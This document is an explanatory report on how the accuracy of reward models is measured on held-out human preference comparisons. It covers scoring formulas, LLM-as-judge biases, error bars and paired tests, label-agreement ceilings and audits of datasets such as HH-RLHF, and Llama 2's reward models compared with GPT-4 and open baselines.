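# Measuring the accuracy of reward models on held-out preference data, with GPT-4 and open models as baselines

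## What a reward model's accuracy measures

A reward model is a machine-learning model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score, which should be higher the more people would prefer that answer. Developers train it on comparisons in which people saw two answers to the same prompt and marked the one they liked better. They then use the scores to train a language model, or to pick the best of several answers from one. To check whether the scores match people's preferences, developers usually keep some of the labelled comparisons out of the training data as a held-out test set. The reward model's accuracy is the share of these held-out comparisons in which it scores the preferred answer higher.

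A reward model's accuracy is hard to interpret on its own, so researchers report it alongside the accuracies of other models. Some of these are open baselines, which are publicly released reward models that anyone can run on the same comparisons. Others are general-purpose language models such as OpenAI's GPT-4, which is prompted to say which of two answers is better, a task it was not trained for.

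### How comparisons become scores

A labeller who sees two answers may pick one, declare a tie, or rate on a scale how much better one is. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers usually reduce these replies to preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, a chosen answer (the one the labeller preferred) and a rejected answer. Some developers instead ask for a ranking of four or more answers, and every two answers in the ranking yield a pair.

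To get from pairs to scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It assumes that each answer has a score and that only the difference between two scores decides how likely a person is to prefer one answer to the other:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

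Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the answers, and r is the score. If the two answers score 2.0 and 1.2, the difference is 0.8, and the predicted chance that a person prefers the first answer is 1/(1 + e^−0.8), or about 69%. Scores of 102.0 and 101.2 would give the same 69%. The zero point is arbitrary, so a score of 2.0 is meaningful only in comparison with another score.

Training then looks for scores that make the labellers' actual choices probable. For a pair with chosen answer y_c and rejected answer y_r, the loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) is

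$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

The loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37, if the labeller chose the answer with the score of 2.0, and −ln 0.31, or 1.17, if the labeller chose the other one. Each training step pushes the chosen answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down, most strongly for the pairs that the model currently gets most wrong.

A reward model is normally a language model with one added linear layer. In the standard design, described in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), this layer converts the model's internal state at the last token of the answer into a single number, the score. Most developers train on the preference pairs only once, because further passes tend to fit the quirks of those pairs.

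In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the finished reward model stands in for the labellers. The policy, which is the language model in training, writes answers to a stream of prompts; the reward model scores them; and an optimisation algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Developers hold the policy back with a penalty for moving away from a frozen copy of itself, the reference model:

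$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL term (Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. One reason for the penalty is that a reward model is only accurate on text similar to its training data, and a policy that moves far enough from the reference model will produce text unlike that data.

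Best-of-N selection is much simpler than reinforcement learning and doesn't change the language model. The system samples N answers to a prompt, scores each with the reward model and returns the one with the highest score. If four answers score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the user sees the first. Only the order of the scores matters, whereas reinforcement learning also depends on their size.

### Three ways to reach a verdict on a pair

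The accuracy test works on any system that can rank two answers, which this report calls a scorer. A standard reward model scores each answer separately, with the prompt, so the order in which the answers are presented cannot affect the result. The answer with the higher score ranks first.

A language model can also serve as a reward model without having a score output at all, if its developers trained it by direct preference optimization (DPO). This method, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), trains the policy on preference pairs directly and skips the separate reward model. It rests on a piece of algebra. The policy that exactly maximises the RLHF objective above has a known form:

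$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, and it is there to make the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the score gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Computing Z(x) is impractical for a real language model. But Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both answers in a pair and cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The remaining term, the implicit reward, measures how much more probable the answer has become compared with the reference model.

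In a hypothetical example, the trained model gives answer A a log-probability of −40, and the reference model gives it −42. For answer B, the values are −35 and −36. Training raised A's log-probability by 2 and B's by only 1, so A is scored as the better answer, even though the trained model is about 150 times more likely to write B. This comparison requires both models, so Lambert and colleagues could score DPO models only where the reference model was available.

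A general-purpose judge works from a prompt. In the version that Lambert reprints, the prompt tells the model to act as an impartial judge, supplies the user's question and both answers, asks for a short explanation, and asks for a final letter: A or B for the better answer, C for a tie. The judge does see the answers together, and that creates a difficulty that a standard reward model does not have. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), the paper that made the method popular, tested several judges by swapping the order of two similar answers. All of them showed a strong position bias, and most favoured whichever answer came first. (Judges have other biases too, such as a liking for long answers.)

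To address position bias, researchers commonly run the judge once with the responses in each order and record a tie if the two verdicts conflict, according to the survey *From Generation to Judgment* (2024). *Judging the Judges* (2026) still lists swapping as the most common remedy. *JudgeLM* (2023) objects that swapping doubles the computation without making the judge more reliable. The objection is fair, since swapping reveals the judge's bias but doesn't remove it.

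When a judge sees a preference pair in both orders and picks a different answer each time, the result is a tie. Each pair has only one chosen answer, so a researcher can count the tie as an error, give it half a point, or drop the pair. This choice can change the measured accuracy a lot, so a judge's reported accuracy is incomplete without the tie rule. For example, a judge that picks at random is right in both orders on a quarter of the pairs, wrong in both on another quarter, and inconsistent on the remaining half. Its accuracy is 25% if ties count as errors, and 50% if they get half a point or are dropped. A judge that always picks the first answer gets 0% if ties count as errors and 50% if they get half a point.

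### The accuracy formula, and what it leaves out

For a scorer that gives each answer a number, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Elephant in the Room*, write the definition as a count:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\,r(x_i, y_{c,i}) > r(x_i, y_{r,i})\,\big]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the chosen answer of pair i has the higher score and 0 otherwise, and N is the number of pairs. Because the inequality is strict, a tie counts as an error. For a judge, the bracket equals 1 when the judge picks the chosen answer.

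Five invented pairs show the count at work. The first is the worked pair from above.

| Pair | Chosen answer's score | Rejected answer's score | Margin | Predicted preference | Loss | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.2 | +0.8 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.50 | +0.01 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 3 | 4.0 | −1.0 | +5.0 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 1.4 | −0.3 | 0.43 | 0.85 | 0 |
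| 5 | −0.6 | −2.1 | +1.5 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 1 |

The reward model ranks four of the five pairs correctly, so its accuracy is 80%. Pairs 2 and 3 each count as one correct ranking, although the margin is 5 on pair 3 and only 0.01 on pair 2, where the model was close to 50/50.

Accuracy changes only when the two scores in a pair switch order, while the training loss also depends on the size of the margin. In the table, the accuracy is 80% and the average loss over the five pairs is 0.42. If the margin on pair 4 were −3.0 instead of −0.3, the average loss would double to 0.86, but the accuracy would stay at 80%. If the rejected answer of pair 2 scored 0.52 instead of 0.50, the average loss would hardly change, but the accuracy would fall to 60%.

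*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that accuracy depends only on how a reward model ranks answers, not on how far apart it scores them. The gaps between scores matter little for best-of-N selection, which picks the same answer as long as the order is unchanged. They do matter for reinforcement learning, and the paper proves that a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy more slowly than an inaccurate one.

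Accuracy also ignores how strongly the labeller preferred one answer to the other. A pair in which one answer is dangerous nonsense counts as much as a pair of good answers that differ only in phrasing. Most published accuracies are plain counts, but a few tests take margins into account. One part of *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses questions with several correct answers and checks whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the right ones.

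### Chance levels

A scorer that guesses at random gets half of all pairs right, so an accuracy of 60% is 10 points better than chance. The highest achievable accuracy is often well below 100%, because labellers disagree with one another. Accuracy can also fall below 50%. When Liu and colleagues ran several public reward models on a cleaned-up set of comparisons about helpfulness, Beaver-7B scored 25.4%. Random guessing would not produce that score on a large test set. The model was ranking answers by something that conflicted with the labels, and reversing all its choices would have given an accuracy of about 75%.

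Some newer tests offer four answers, one right and three wrong, and count a success only when the right one ranks first. Random guessing then gives 25%. This is higher than the one in eight expected from three independent comparisons, because a right answer that happens to score high is likely to beat all three rivals. This dependence also means that no fixed rule converts accuracy on pairs into accuracy on fours. Malik and colleagues chose the format because the lower score from guessing leaves more room between random guessing and the strongest models. A judge can either pick the best of the four or rate each answer separately. Malik and colleagues tried both methods and reported whichever worked better for each model.

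### How precise an accuracy is

A test set is a sample. Another thousand comparisons from the same source would have given a somewhat different accuracy, and the standard error estimates by how much. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide written at the AI company Anthropic, gives the formula for results that are either right or wrong:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For an accuracy of 58.6% on 1,000 pairs, the standard error is the square root of 0.586 × 0.414 / 1,000, or 1.56 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, about 3 points, in each direction, from 55.5% to 61.7%. This accuracy is clearly better than chance, but the sample is too small to distinguish it from 60%. Halving the width of the interval would take four times as many pairs.

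The formula assumes that the pairs are independent draws, but preference data often break that assumption. Lambert notes that OpenAI's InstructGPT project had labellers rank between four and nine answers per prompt. Nine ranked answers make 36 pairs, so a thousand pairs could come from fewer than thirty prompts, and a scorer that handles one prompt badly may get many pairs wrong. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which treat each group of related items as the sampled unit. On one reading-comprehension test, where many questions shared a passage, the clustered standard error was three times the naive one.

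Judges add another source of variation because a judge that samples its text may pick a different winner on a second run, whereas a standard reward model returns the same score every time. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this prediction noise and separates it from data noise, which comes from the choice of test items. Averaging over repeated runs reduces only prediction noise, so reducing data noise requires a larger test set.

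A common trick, listed by Lambert, is to set the judge's sampling temperature, which controls the randomness of its wording, to zero. Miller advises against it and gives the example of a true-or-false test on which a model's chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. At temperature zero, each of those chances rounds to 0 or 1. This triples the variance that re-running can't remove, from 1/12 to 1/4, which is also the total variance of a single ordinary run. In this example, repeated runs at temperature zero agree perfectly, but their estimate is no more precise than that single run's.

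### Comparing two scorers on the same pairs

Suppose that scorers A and B judge the same 1,000 pairs, and A gets 586 right while B gets 610. If the test set happens to contain many easy pairs, both scorers benefit, and that luck cancels out of the difference between them. Treating the results as two separate experiments discards this information. It gives a difference of 2.4 points with a standard error of 2.2, which could easily be due to luck.

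McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, keeps it. Let b be the number of pairs that only A gets right and c the number that only B gets right. The statistic, in the form that *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses, is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The pairs on which the scorers agree do not appear in it, because they carry no information about which scorer is better.

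If A alone is right on 36 pairs and B alone on 60, the statistic is 23²/96, or 5.5, and B's lead is unlikely to be luck (p ≈ 0.02). If the scorers disagree more often at the same accuracies, with A alone right on 186 pairs and B alone on 210, the statistic drops to 23²/396, or 1.3, and the lead could easily be luck. The published accuracies are 58.6% and 61.0% in both cases, so judging whether the lead is luck requires both scorers' verdicts on each pair. When a judge earns half points for ties, results are no longer simply right or wrong, so Miller's more general method applies. It takes the difference between the two scorers' results on each pair and computes the standard error of those differences.

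Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, reanalysed 40 comparisons between language models on a public leaderboard and found that the unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many test items as the paired test. Even so, 11 of the 40 rankings rested on too few items to meet the usual standard of an 80% chance of detecting a gap of the observed size. These comparisons used general tests of language models, but the same arithmetic applies to reward models.

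Many papers report accuracies but not the verdict on each pair, so readers have to estimate the standard error of the difference between two models. Wang's rule of thumb, drawn from a very large number of model comparisons, is that this standard error roughly equals that of a single accuracy. With accuracies around 58.6% on 1,000 pairs, a lead would then have to exceed about 3 points to deserve much trust. Wang compared language models answering questions in areas such as coding and mathematics, and they tended to succeed and fail on the same items. The errors of a trained reward model and a prompted judge may overlap less. If their errors were entirely unrelated, the lead would have to exceed 4.3 points.

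## 2020–2022: test sets held out from a laboratory's own labels

The first reported accuracies for reward models of this kind came from laboratories that hired their own labellers and held out some of the labels for testing. The tests were in-distribution, meaning that the training and test pairs came from the same kinds of prompts, the same answer-writing models and the same labellers. High accuracy on such a test is good evidence that a reward model has learned those labellers' choices, but much weaker evidence that it can predict other people's choices or choices about other kinds of text.

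### OpenAI's summaries of Reddit posts

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained reward models at OpenAI to judge short summaries. They started from Reddit posts whose authors had added a summary. They deleted nearly 20,000 exact duplicates and filtered for quality and length, which left 123,169 posts, and held out about 5% of these. For each post they gathered summaries from several sources, including the post's author and language models, and labellers compared two at a time. The published data contain 64,832 comparisons.

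The researchers controlled quality closely, giving labellers paid training and keeping only those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. Before seeing the post, labellers wrote down their interpretation of each summary. They then marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better than the other.

The researchers trained each reward model 3 to 10 times from different random starting points and kept the best run. A run can score best partly by luck, which would inflate its accuracy on the posts used to choose it, so they made the choice on 1,913 of the held-out posts and left those posts out of the evaluations they reported.

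The larger of the two main reward models, with 6.7 billion parameters, agreed with labellers about 70% of the time on most Reddit summaries. In the Reddit comparisons below, both summaries in a pair come from the same language model, so a scorer can't do well just by recognising the stronger model's output. The ± values are standard errors.

| Model that wrote both summaries | Reward model agrees with a labeller | Two labellers agree |
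|---|---|---|
| 1.3B model trained on human-written summaries | 70.8% ± 1.8 | 68.6% ± 1.7 |
| 6.7B model trained on human-written summaries | 69.7% ± 1.1 | 70.8% ± 2.6 |
| 6.7B model trained by reinforcement learning | 62.3% ± 2.1 | 60.4% ± 5.9 |

The reward model predicted a labeller's choice about as well as another labeller did. On news articles, which it had never trained on, it agreed with the labeller 66.5% of the time, compared with 66.9% for a second labeller. Simple rules were much less accurate. Picking the longer summary matched the labellers on 54% to 57% of the Reddit pairs, and ROUGE, a standard measure of word overlap with a reference summary, did no better.

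Accuracy was lowest on summaries from the policy already trained with reinforcement learning. Labellers also agreed with each other least on these summaries, so the pairs were probably harder to judge.

Doubling the number of training comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. At that rate, gaining 5 points from data alone would take more than twenty times as many comparisons.

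### Anthropic's conversations

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, moved the test to open-ended dialogue. Crowdworkers chatted with language models, mostly of 52 billion parameters, and saw two replies at every turn. In the helpfulness task they picked the better reply. In the harmlessness task they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. That reply becomes the rejected answer when training a reward model for harmlessness.

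The data, which researchers usually call HH-RLHF, came in three batches:

| Batch | Source of the replies | Comparisons (helpful / harmless) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A prompted-style model without reinforcement learning | 44,000 / 42,000 | 74% |
| Rejection sampling | Best-of-N, usually with N = 16 | 52,000 / 2,000 | 70% |
| Online | Policies retrained roughly weekly for five weeks | 22,000 / 0 | 67% |

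The standard split used 95% of the comparisons for training and 5% for testing. All the accuracies come from one reward model, trained on all three batches. Its accuracy fell as the replies improved, which Bai and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of telling good replies apart. A laboratory that retests on fresh data from an improving policy may therefore see accuracy fall even though its reward model is no worse.

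The crowdworkers could also rate the strength of their preference, and Bai and colleagues dropped every comparison with the weakest rating. The test set therefore has fewer near-ties than real use would produce, which probably raises the measured accuracies somewhat. But they did much less than OpenAI to make the labels uniform. They spot-checked workers' writing but did not filter workers by agreement. In a later comparison, their own choices matched the crowdworkers' only about 63% of the time.

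HH-RLHF became a common benchmark because Anthropic published it. Meta's Llama 2 paper reported 72.0% accuracy on the helpfulness part in 2023, and RewardBench reused it along with other early test sets in 2024.

### InstructGPT and Reddit votes

OpenAI's InstructGPT project, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), applied the same method to general instructions, using comparisons to make GPT-3 models more helpful. Its reward models had at most 6 billion parameters. Its main contribution to testing was a second kind of held-out set, containing comparisons by labellers whose choices were not used in training.

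Stanford Human Preferences (SHP) took its labels from Reddit votes instead of hired labellers. Votes are cheap and come from people interested enough to read the thread, but they measure something slightly different from a labeller's judgment, because a vote total combines many readers, each of whom may have seen only some of the comments. Older comments have also had more time to collect votes, so anyone who builds a test from votes has to account for posting times.

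Researchers who use SHP usually cite *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) as its source. The paper proposes measuring a dataset's difficulty by how much information a given model can extract from the inputs, because a gap between models and humans does little to explain why individual items are hard. This applies well to labels based on votes, since even a very capable model cannot recover the label from the text if a comment won because of when it appeared.

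### Four ways to hold out a comparison

"Held out" can describe quite different tests, depending on what stays out of the training data.

| Kept out of training | Leak this closes | What training and test may still share |
|---|---|---|
| The pair | The scorer has already seen this comparison | Prompts, answers, labellers, period |
| The prompt or conversation | The scorer has seen the same answers in other pairs | Labellers, period |
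| The labeller | The scorer has learned one person's habits | Prompts, period |
| Everything after a date | The scorer has seen material from the test period | Recurring prompts, long-serving labellers |

Splitting by pair is the weakest option, especially when labellers rank several answers at once. Suppose a labeller ranks A above B and B above C. If A–B and B–C are in the training set and A–C is in the test set, a reward model can get A–C right by memorising that A won and C lost. When a labeller ranks nine answers, each appears in eight pairs, so almost every answer in a random 5% test set would also appear in the training pairs.

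Splitting by prompt keeps the same prompt from appearing in both the training and test sets, and Stiennon and colleagues did this by holding out whole posts. They also removed duplicate posts, which could otherwise have ended up on both sides of the split. For dialogue, the natural unit to split by is the conversation, since Anthropic's conversations typically contain about four comparisons, and the later comparisons include the earlier turns word for word.

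Splitting the data by labeller, as in InstructGPT's extra test, checks whether a reward model has learned the tastes of particular labellers. If a few prolific workers supply most of the labels, the model can gain accuracy by learning that they like, say, bullet points. This is a realistic concern, since roughly 20 crowdworkers produced about 80% of the data early in Anthropic's project. OpenAI's summary data offer some reassurance, because the larger reward model agreed with the researchers on 78.0% (± 3.9) of the pairs from the 1.3B model, a higher rate than with the labellers. But the researchers had trained those labellers to share their standards, so this is a mild test of transfer to new people.

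Splitting by date protects against changes over time. Stiennon and colleagues checked for "labeler drift", a gradual shift in labellers' criteria, by putting the same type of comparison into most batches, and found that preference rates stayed roughly constant. Bai and colleagues had a changing pool of crowdworkers and thought that its quality had probably improved. Their reward model had trained on other comparisons from the same weeks as their online test set, so the 67% accuracy on that set is not a forecast of accuracy on later data.

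When test pairs were written matters even more once a test set is public, because anyone can then train on them, deliberately or by accident. Only pairs written after a scorer's training ended are certain to be new to it.

### How high accuracy can go

The rate at which two labellers agree bounds the highest accuracy a scorer can reach, but doesn't determine it exactly.

For a given pair of answers, let p be the share of labellers who would pick the more popular one, so p is at least one half. A scorer does best by picking the popular answer, which matches a random labeller's choice with probability p. Two random labellers agree if both pick the popular answer or both pick the other one, which has probability p² + (1 − p)².

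It helps to write p = (1 + m)/2, where m is the majority's margin: 0 for an even split and 1 for unanimity. Averaging over all pairs in the test set gives the agreement rate A and the accuracy ceiling C:

$$A = \frac{1 + \mathbb{E}[m^2]}{2}, \qquad C = \frac{1 + \mathbb{E}[m]}{2}$$

Agreement therefore fixes the average of m², which equals 2A − 1, while the ceiling depends on the average of m. Because m lies between 0 and 1, m² is never larger than m, and so the average of m is at least 2A − 1. In the other direction, the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so the average of m is at most √(2A − 1). Putting both limits into the formula for C gives

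$$A \;\le\; C \;\le\; \frac{1 + \sqrt{2A - 1}}{2}$$

If two labellers agree on 75% of pairs, the highest accuracy a scorer can reach is between 75% and about 85%. It is 75% when labellers are unanimous on half of the pairs and evenly split on the rest, because a perfect scorer gets all of the first half right and, by chance, half of the second. It is about 85% when every pair splits labellers about 85 to 15. Two labellers then agree 0.85² + 0.15² of the time, or roughly 75%, while a scorer that always sides with the majority is right on 85% of pairs.

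These two test sets would need different remedies. If each test label were the majority vote of three labellers, the ceiling in the 85-to-15 case would rise to about 94%, because one labeller's mistake would no longer decide the label. The ceiling in the other case would stay at 75%, because where labellers choose at random, the majority of three votes is no more predictable than a single vote.

The derivation assumes that both labellers are drawn independently and at random from the same pool, and that the test label comes from a member of that pool.

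### Is the ceiling really 60–70%?

On most of these early sets, disagreement among labelers does not cap accuracy at 60% to 70%, so a reward model that scores in the high sixties is not close to the best possible score, though this is commonly claimed.

OpenAI's labellers agreed with each other on 72% of the comparisons in the summarization training data, which puts the ceiling on a reward model's accuracy between 72% and 83%. For InstructGPT, agreement was about 73%, so the range is 73% to 84%. The claim seems to come from treating the agreement rate as the top of each range, when it is the bottom.

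Stiennon and colleagues also give direct evidence that accuracy can exceed the rate at which two labellers agree. On the pairs from the 1.3B model, two labellers agreed 68.6% of the time, but a panel's vote matched a further labeller 74.4% of the time (± 2.0). A score of about 74% must therefore be possible, so the reward model, at 70.8%, had some room for improvement.

Anthropic's 63% measures agreement between two different groups, researchers and crowdworkers, so only the lower end of the formula's range of 63% to 75% is valid here. A scorer that copied the researchers' choices would get 63%. The 75% is not a valid upper limit, because the crowdworkers could agree perfectly among themselves and still differ from the researchers on 37% of pairs, in which case a scorer could reach 100%. The estimate is also imprecise, with a standard error of 2.7 points from about 320 pairs. Bai and colleagues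 suspected that these pairs were unrepresentative because their reward model scored several points lower on them than on the full test set.

The accuracies themselves are more informative. If a reward model gets 74% on the base set, the highest achievable accuracy on that set is at least about 74%.

The claim could still be right for the hardest comparisons. Agreement of 60.4% on summaries from the reinforcement-learning policy implies a ceiling between 60% and 73%, but even this range is uncertain because the estimate rests on few shared labels. The reward model reached 67% on Anthropic's online batch, but no agreement rate between crowdworkers is available to estimate a ceiling for that batch.

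### Audits of Anthropic's labels

Some of the disagreement in HH-RLHF comes from wrong labels, and researchers have tried to find them with newer language models. In 2024, Liu and colleagues ignored the original labels and asked GPT-4 four times which answer in each training and test pair was better. They kept a pair if at least three of the four verdicts agreed, unless the chosen answer was toxic, the two answers were identical or one of them was empty. Beaver-7B's below-chance score in the previous section comes from these cleaned comparisons.

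Removing empty and identical answers is uncontroversial because they are clear defects. Many of the two-against-two pairs, though, are probably close calls on which people would also disagree, so removing them makes the test easier as well as cleaner. Starling-34B, the best reward model that Liu and colleagues tried, scored 80.2% on the cleaned version of the mixed test set. That score isn't comparable to Anthropic's 67% to 74%, because GPT-4 had chosen the pairs and revised the labels, which would favor a reward model whose preferences resemble GPT-4's.

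Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, looked for labelling errors in the 8,552 pairs of the test split. For each pair, they found the 15 pairs with the most similar prompts. They measured the probability a language model assigned to the human label, first on its own and then with one of the similar pairs and its label shown beforehand. An unusually large shift in either direction suggests that the label conflicts with those of similar pairs or was implausible to begin with. They flagged the 450 most extreme pairs, matched each with the similar pair that contradicted it most, and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro whether either label was objectively wrong.

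Gemini confirmed 191 errors. In one, a user who has had a few drinks asks whether it is safe to drive. The labeller preferred an answer that suggests trying to drive as a test over one that advises taking the bus or getting a ride.

The number of the 191 counted as real errors depends on how strict the arbitration is. Song and colleagues repeated the exercise with Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8. At least two of the three models confirmed 118 errors, and all three confirmed only 38. Nobody collected new human labels, and language models may share preferences that people don't.

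Correcting the labels barely moved measured accuracy. A model trained by direct preference optimization on the original training data scored as follows:

| Version of the test split | Pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original (valid pairs) | 8,535 | 68.45% |
| 191 errors removed | 8,344 | 69.19% |
| Errors repaired: 142 labels reversed, 49 pairs dropped | 8,486 | 69.18% |

Removing the 191 pairs could change the model's accuracy only slightly, because they make up 2.2% of the split. If the model had disagreed with the faulty label on all of them, removing them would have raised its accuracy only to 70.0%. It agreed with the faulty label on about 69.

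But the 191 errors come only from the roughly 5% of pairs that the audit sent to the arbitrator as suspects. Song and colleagues also ran Gemini on randomly chosen pairs for comparison, and its output contradicted the label on 18.4% of them, compared with 31.5% of the flagged pairs. If 18.4% of the labels in the whole split were wrong, that would be about 1,570 labels, and correcting them could change accuracies by many points. Since all three arbitrators agreed on only a fifth of the confirmed errors, 18.4% is more likely too high than too low, though by how much is unclear.

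Repairing the flagged training pairs also raised accuracy on the original test split, from 68.45% to 68.96%. This gain alone could be luck, because the standard error of a single accuracy on 8,535 pairs is about as large, half a point, and there was only one full training run per condition.

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger figure for noise. Cleanlab, a program that looks for suspicious labels, flagged 39% of HH-RLHF and 48% of SHP. These are shares of individual answers, not of comparisons. The paper models each answer separately, and its count for HH-RLHF, 321,600, is exactly twice the number of training pairs. An answer that lost to an excellent one may be better than an answer that beat a terrible one, so a program that sorts single answers into good and bad will flag many labels that were sensible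 as comparisons.

### Errors and real disagreement

Labellers may disagree because one of them made an error, which is a label they would take back after a second look, or because they still prefer different answers after reading both carefully. Both cases lower the agreement rate, and the ceiling formula does not separate the two.

In early versions of Anthropic's harmlessness task, crowdworkers had to provoke harmful behaviour and pick the least harmful reply at the same time. Bai and colleagues noticed that this sometimes confused the workers, and that the confusion often led to mistakes in the data.

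Stiennon and colleagues reprint a case that looks more like real disagreement. In a long post, a woman describes her anxiety about shopping for a wedding dress without her mother. One summary covers more of her worries but attributes to her a doubt she never quite expressed. The other is accurate but covers only a small part of the post. Four labellers chose the first and three chose the second. The two groups weighed coverage and accuracy differently, without either making a mistake.

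OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other on 65% to 80% of comparisons, depending on difficulty, and on about 95% after discussing them. Some of that increase may come from one person deferring to another, but it suggests that many conflicting labels result from haste or overlooked details rather than settled differences in taste.

Relabelling does not help with the remaining cases. A majority vote on the wedding summaries would only show which taste was more common among the people asked. Such a pair has a right answer only if the test specifies whose preference counts.

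### Writing the preference into the test

In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) put the preference into the prompt. For each of 1,097 starting prompts, they had language models write four answers that differ in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. They then had a model write four new prompts, each of which only one of the answers suits. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition, which suits a terse, formal answer. Another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop, which suits a chatty one. Each prompt also comes in two paraphrases.

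Each answer is the chosen one under its own prompt and a rejected one under the other three, so a scorer can't raise its score by favoring answers of higher general quality. If it ranks the four answers in the same order for every prompt, it will get exactly half of the pairs right and pick the best of four exactly a quarter of the time.

Of the 24 scorers that Zhou and Li tested, the trained reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B did best on pairs, scoring 69.97%. The general-purpose model Qwen3-235B did best at picking the best of four answers, scoring 49.27% when it ranked all four at once, with Skywork close behind at 49.16%. Skywork was much more stable, giving the same full ranking under all three phrasings of a prompt 58% of the time, compared with 16% for Qwen3-235B.

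Each prompt includes what its user wants, so labellers' conflicting tastes can't explain these scores. Some items may still be ambiguous. Language models wrote the prompts and answers, other models checked them, and people inspected a random 20%.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 questions from real users about art, lifestyle and society. Each question comes with a rubric, a list of points that the user wanted the answer to address. Gemini-3-Flash wrote a chosen answer that follows the rubric and a rejected answer that deliberately avoids it. For meeting the rubric, human raters gave the chosen answers between 4.8 and 4.9 out of 5 and the rejected answers about 1.5. Both kinds of answer scored above 4.2 on factual accuracy, relevance and helpfulness.

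In the main test, however, the scorers receive only the question and the two answers, without the rubric or the user's history. Ma and colleagues chose this setup because standard reward models have not learned to use such histories, and adding them in raw form lowered performance.

Without that information, a scorer should be close to 50% if the preferences are purely personal. Most scored well above that. Gemini-3-Flash did best, with 72.4% on art, 75.9% on lifestyle and 75.5% on society, and most trained reward models scored between 60% and 75%. Ma and colleagues attribute this to overlap between what individual users want and what people want in general. Consistent with this, raters also scored the chosen answers higher on general helpfulness, at 4.9 to 5.0 against 4.3 to 4.6. Gemini-3-Flash may also have had an advantage in judging answers it had written itself.

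RMGAP therefore tests how well a scorer applies a stated preference, while the main test of Personalized RewardBench tests how well it predicts what an unknown user wanted. The question alone may not allow an accuracy much above 76% in that test.

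## 2023: Llama 2's reward models compared with GPT-4 and open models

In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2, a family of language models whose weights anyone could download. Meta did not release the reward models it had used to train the chat versions, but Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) reported their accuracy in *Llama 2*. They tested the reward models, two open baselines and GPT-4 on held-out comparisons by Meta's own labellers. GPT-4 was less accurate than Meta's models but more accurate than both open baselines, even though OpenAI had not trained it for this task.

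### How Meta collected and held out its comparisons

Meta's labellers wrote a prompt, saw two answers from different variants of the chat model then in development, and had to pick one. They then rated the chosen answer as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better", or "negligibly better or unsure". They compared answers for helpfulness in one task and for safety in another. In the safety task, they were instructed to focus on adversarial prompts, which try to draw out unsafe answers.

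Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches. Touvron and colleagues held out 1,000 from each batch, or about 14,000 in all, and pooled them into two test sets, Meta Helpfulness and Meta Safety. They do not state the size of either set.

Taking the same number of test pairs from every batch gives the early weeks disproportionate weight. The first batch had 5,561 comparisons and the last had 249,356. The first seven batches hold 20% of the data but supply half of the test pairs. Those early pairs were probably easier, because the chat model's answers became harder to tell apart as it improved, and the share of choices that labellers rated only negligibly better rose sharply. The test scores therefore probably overstate how well the reward models could rank answers from the last and best chat models.

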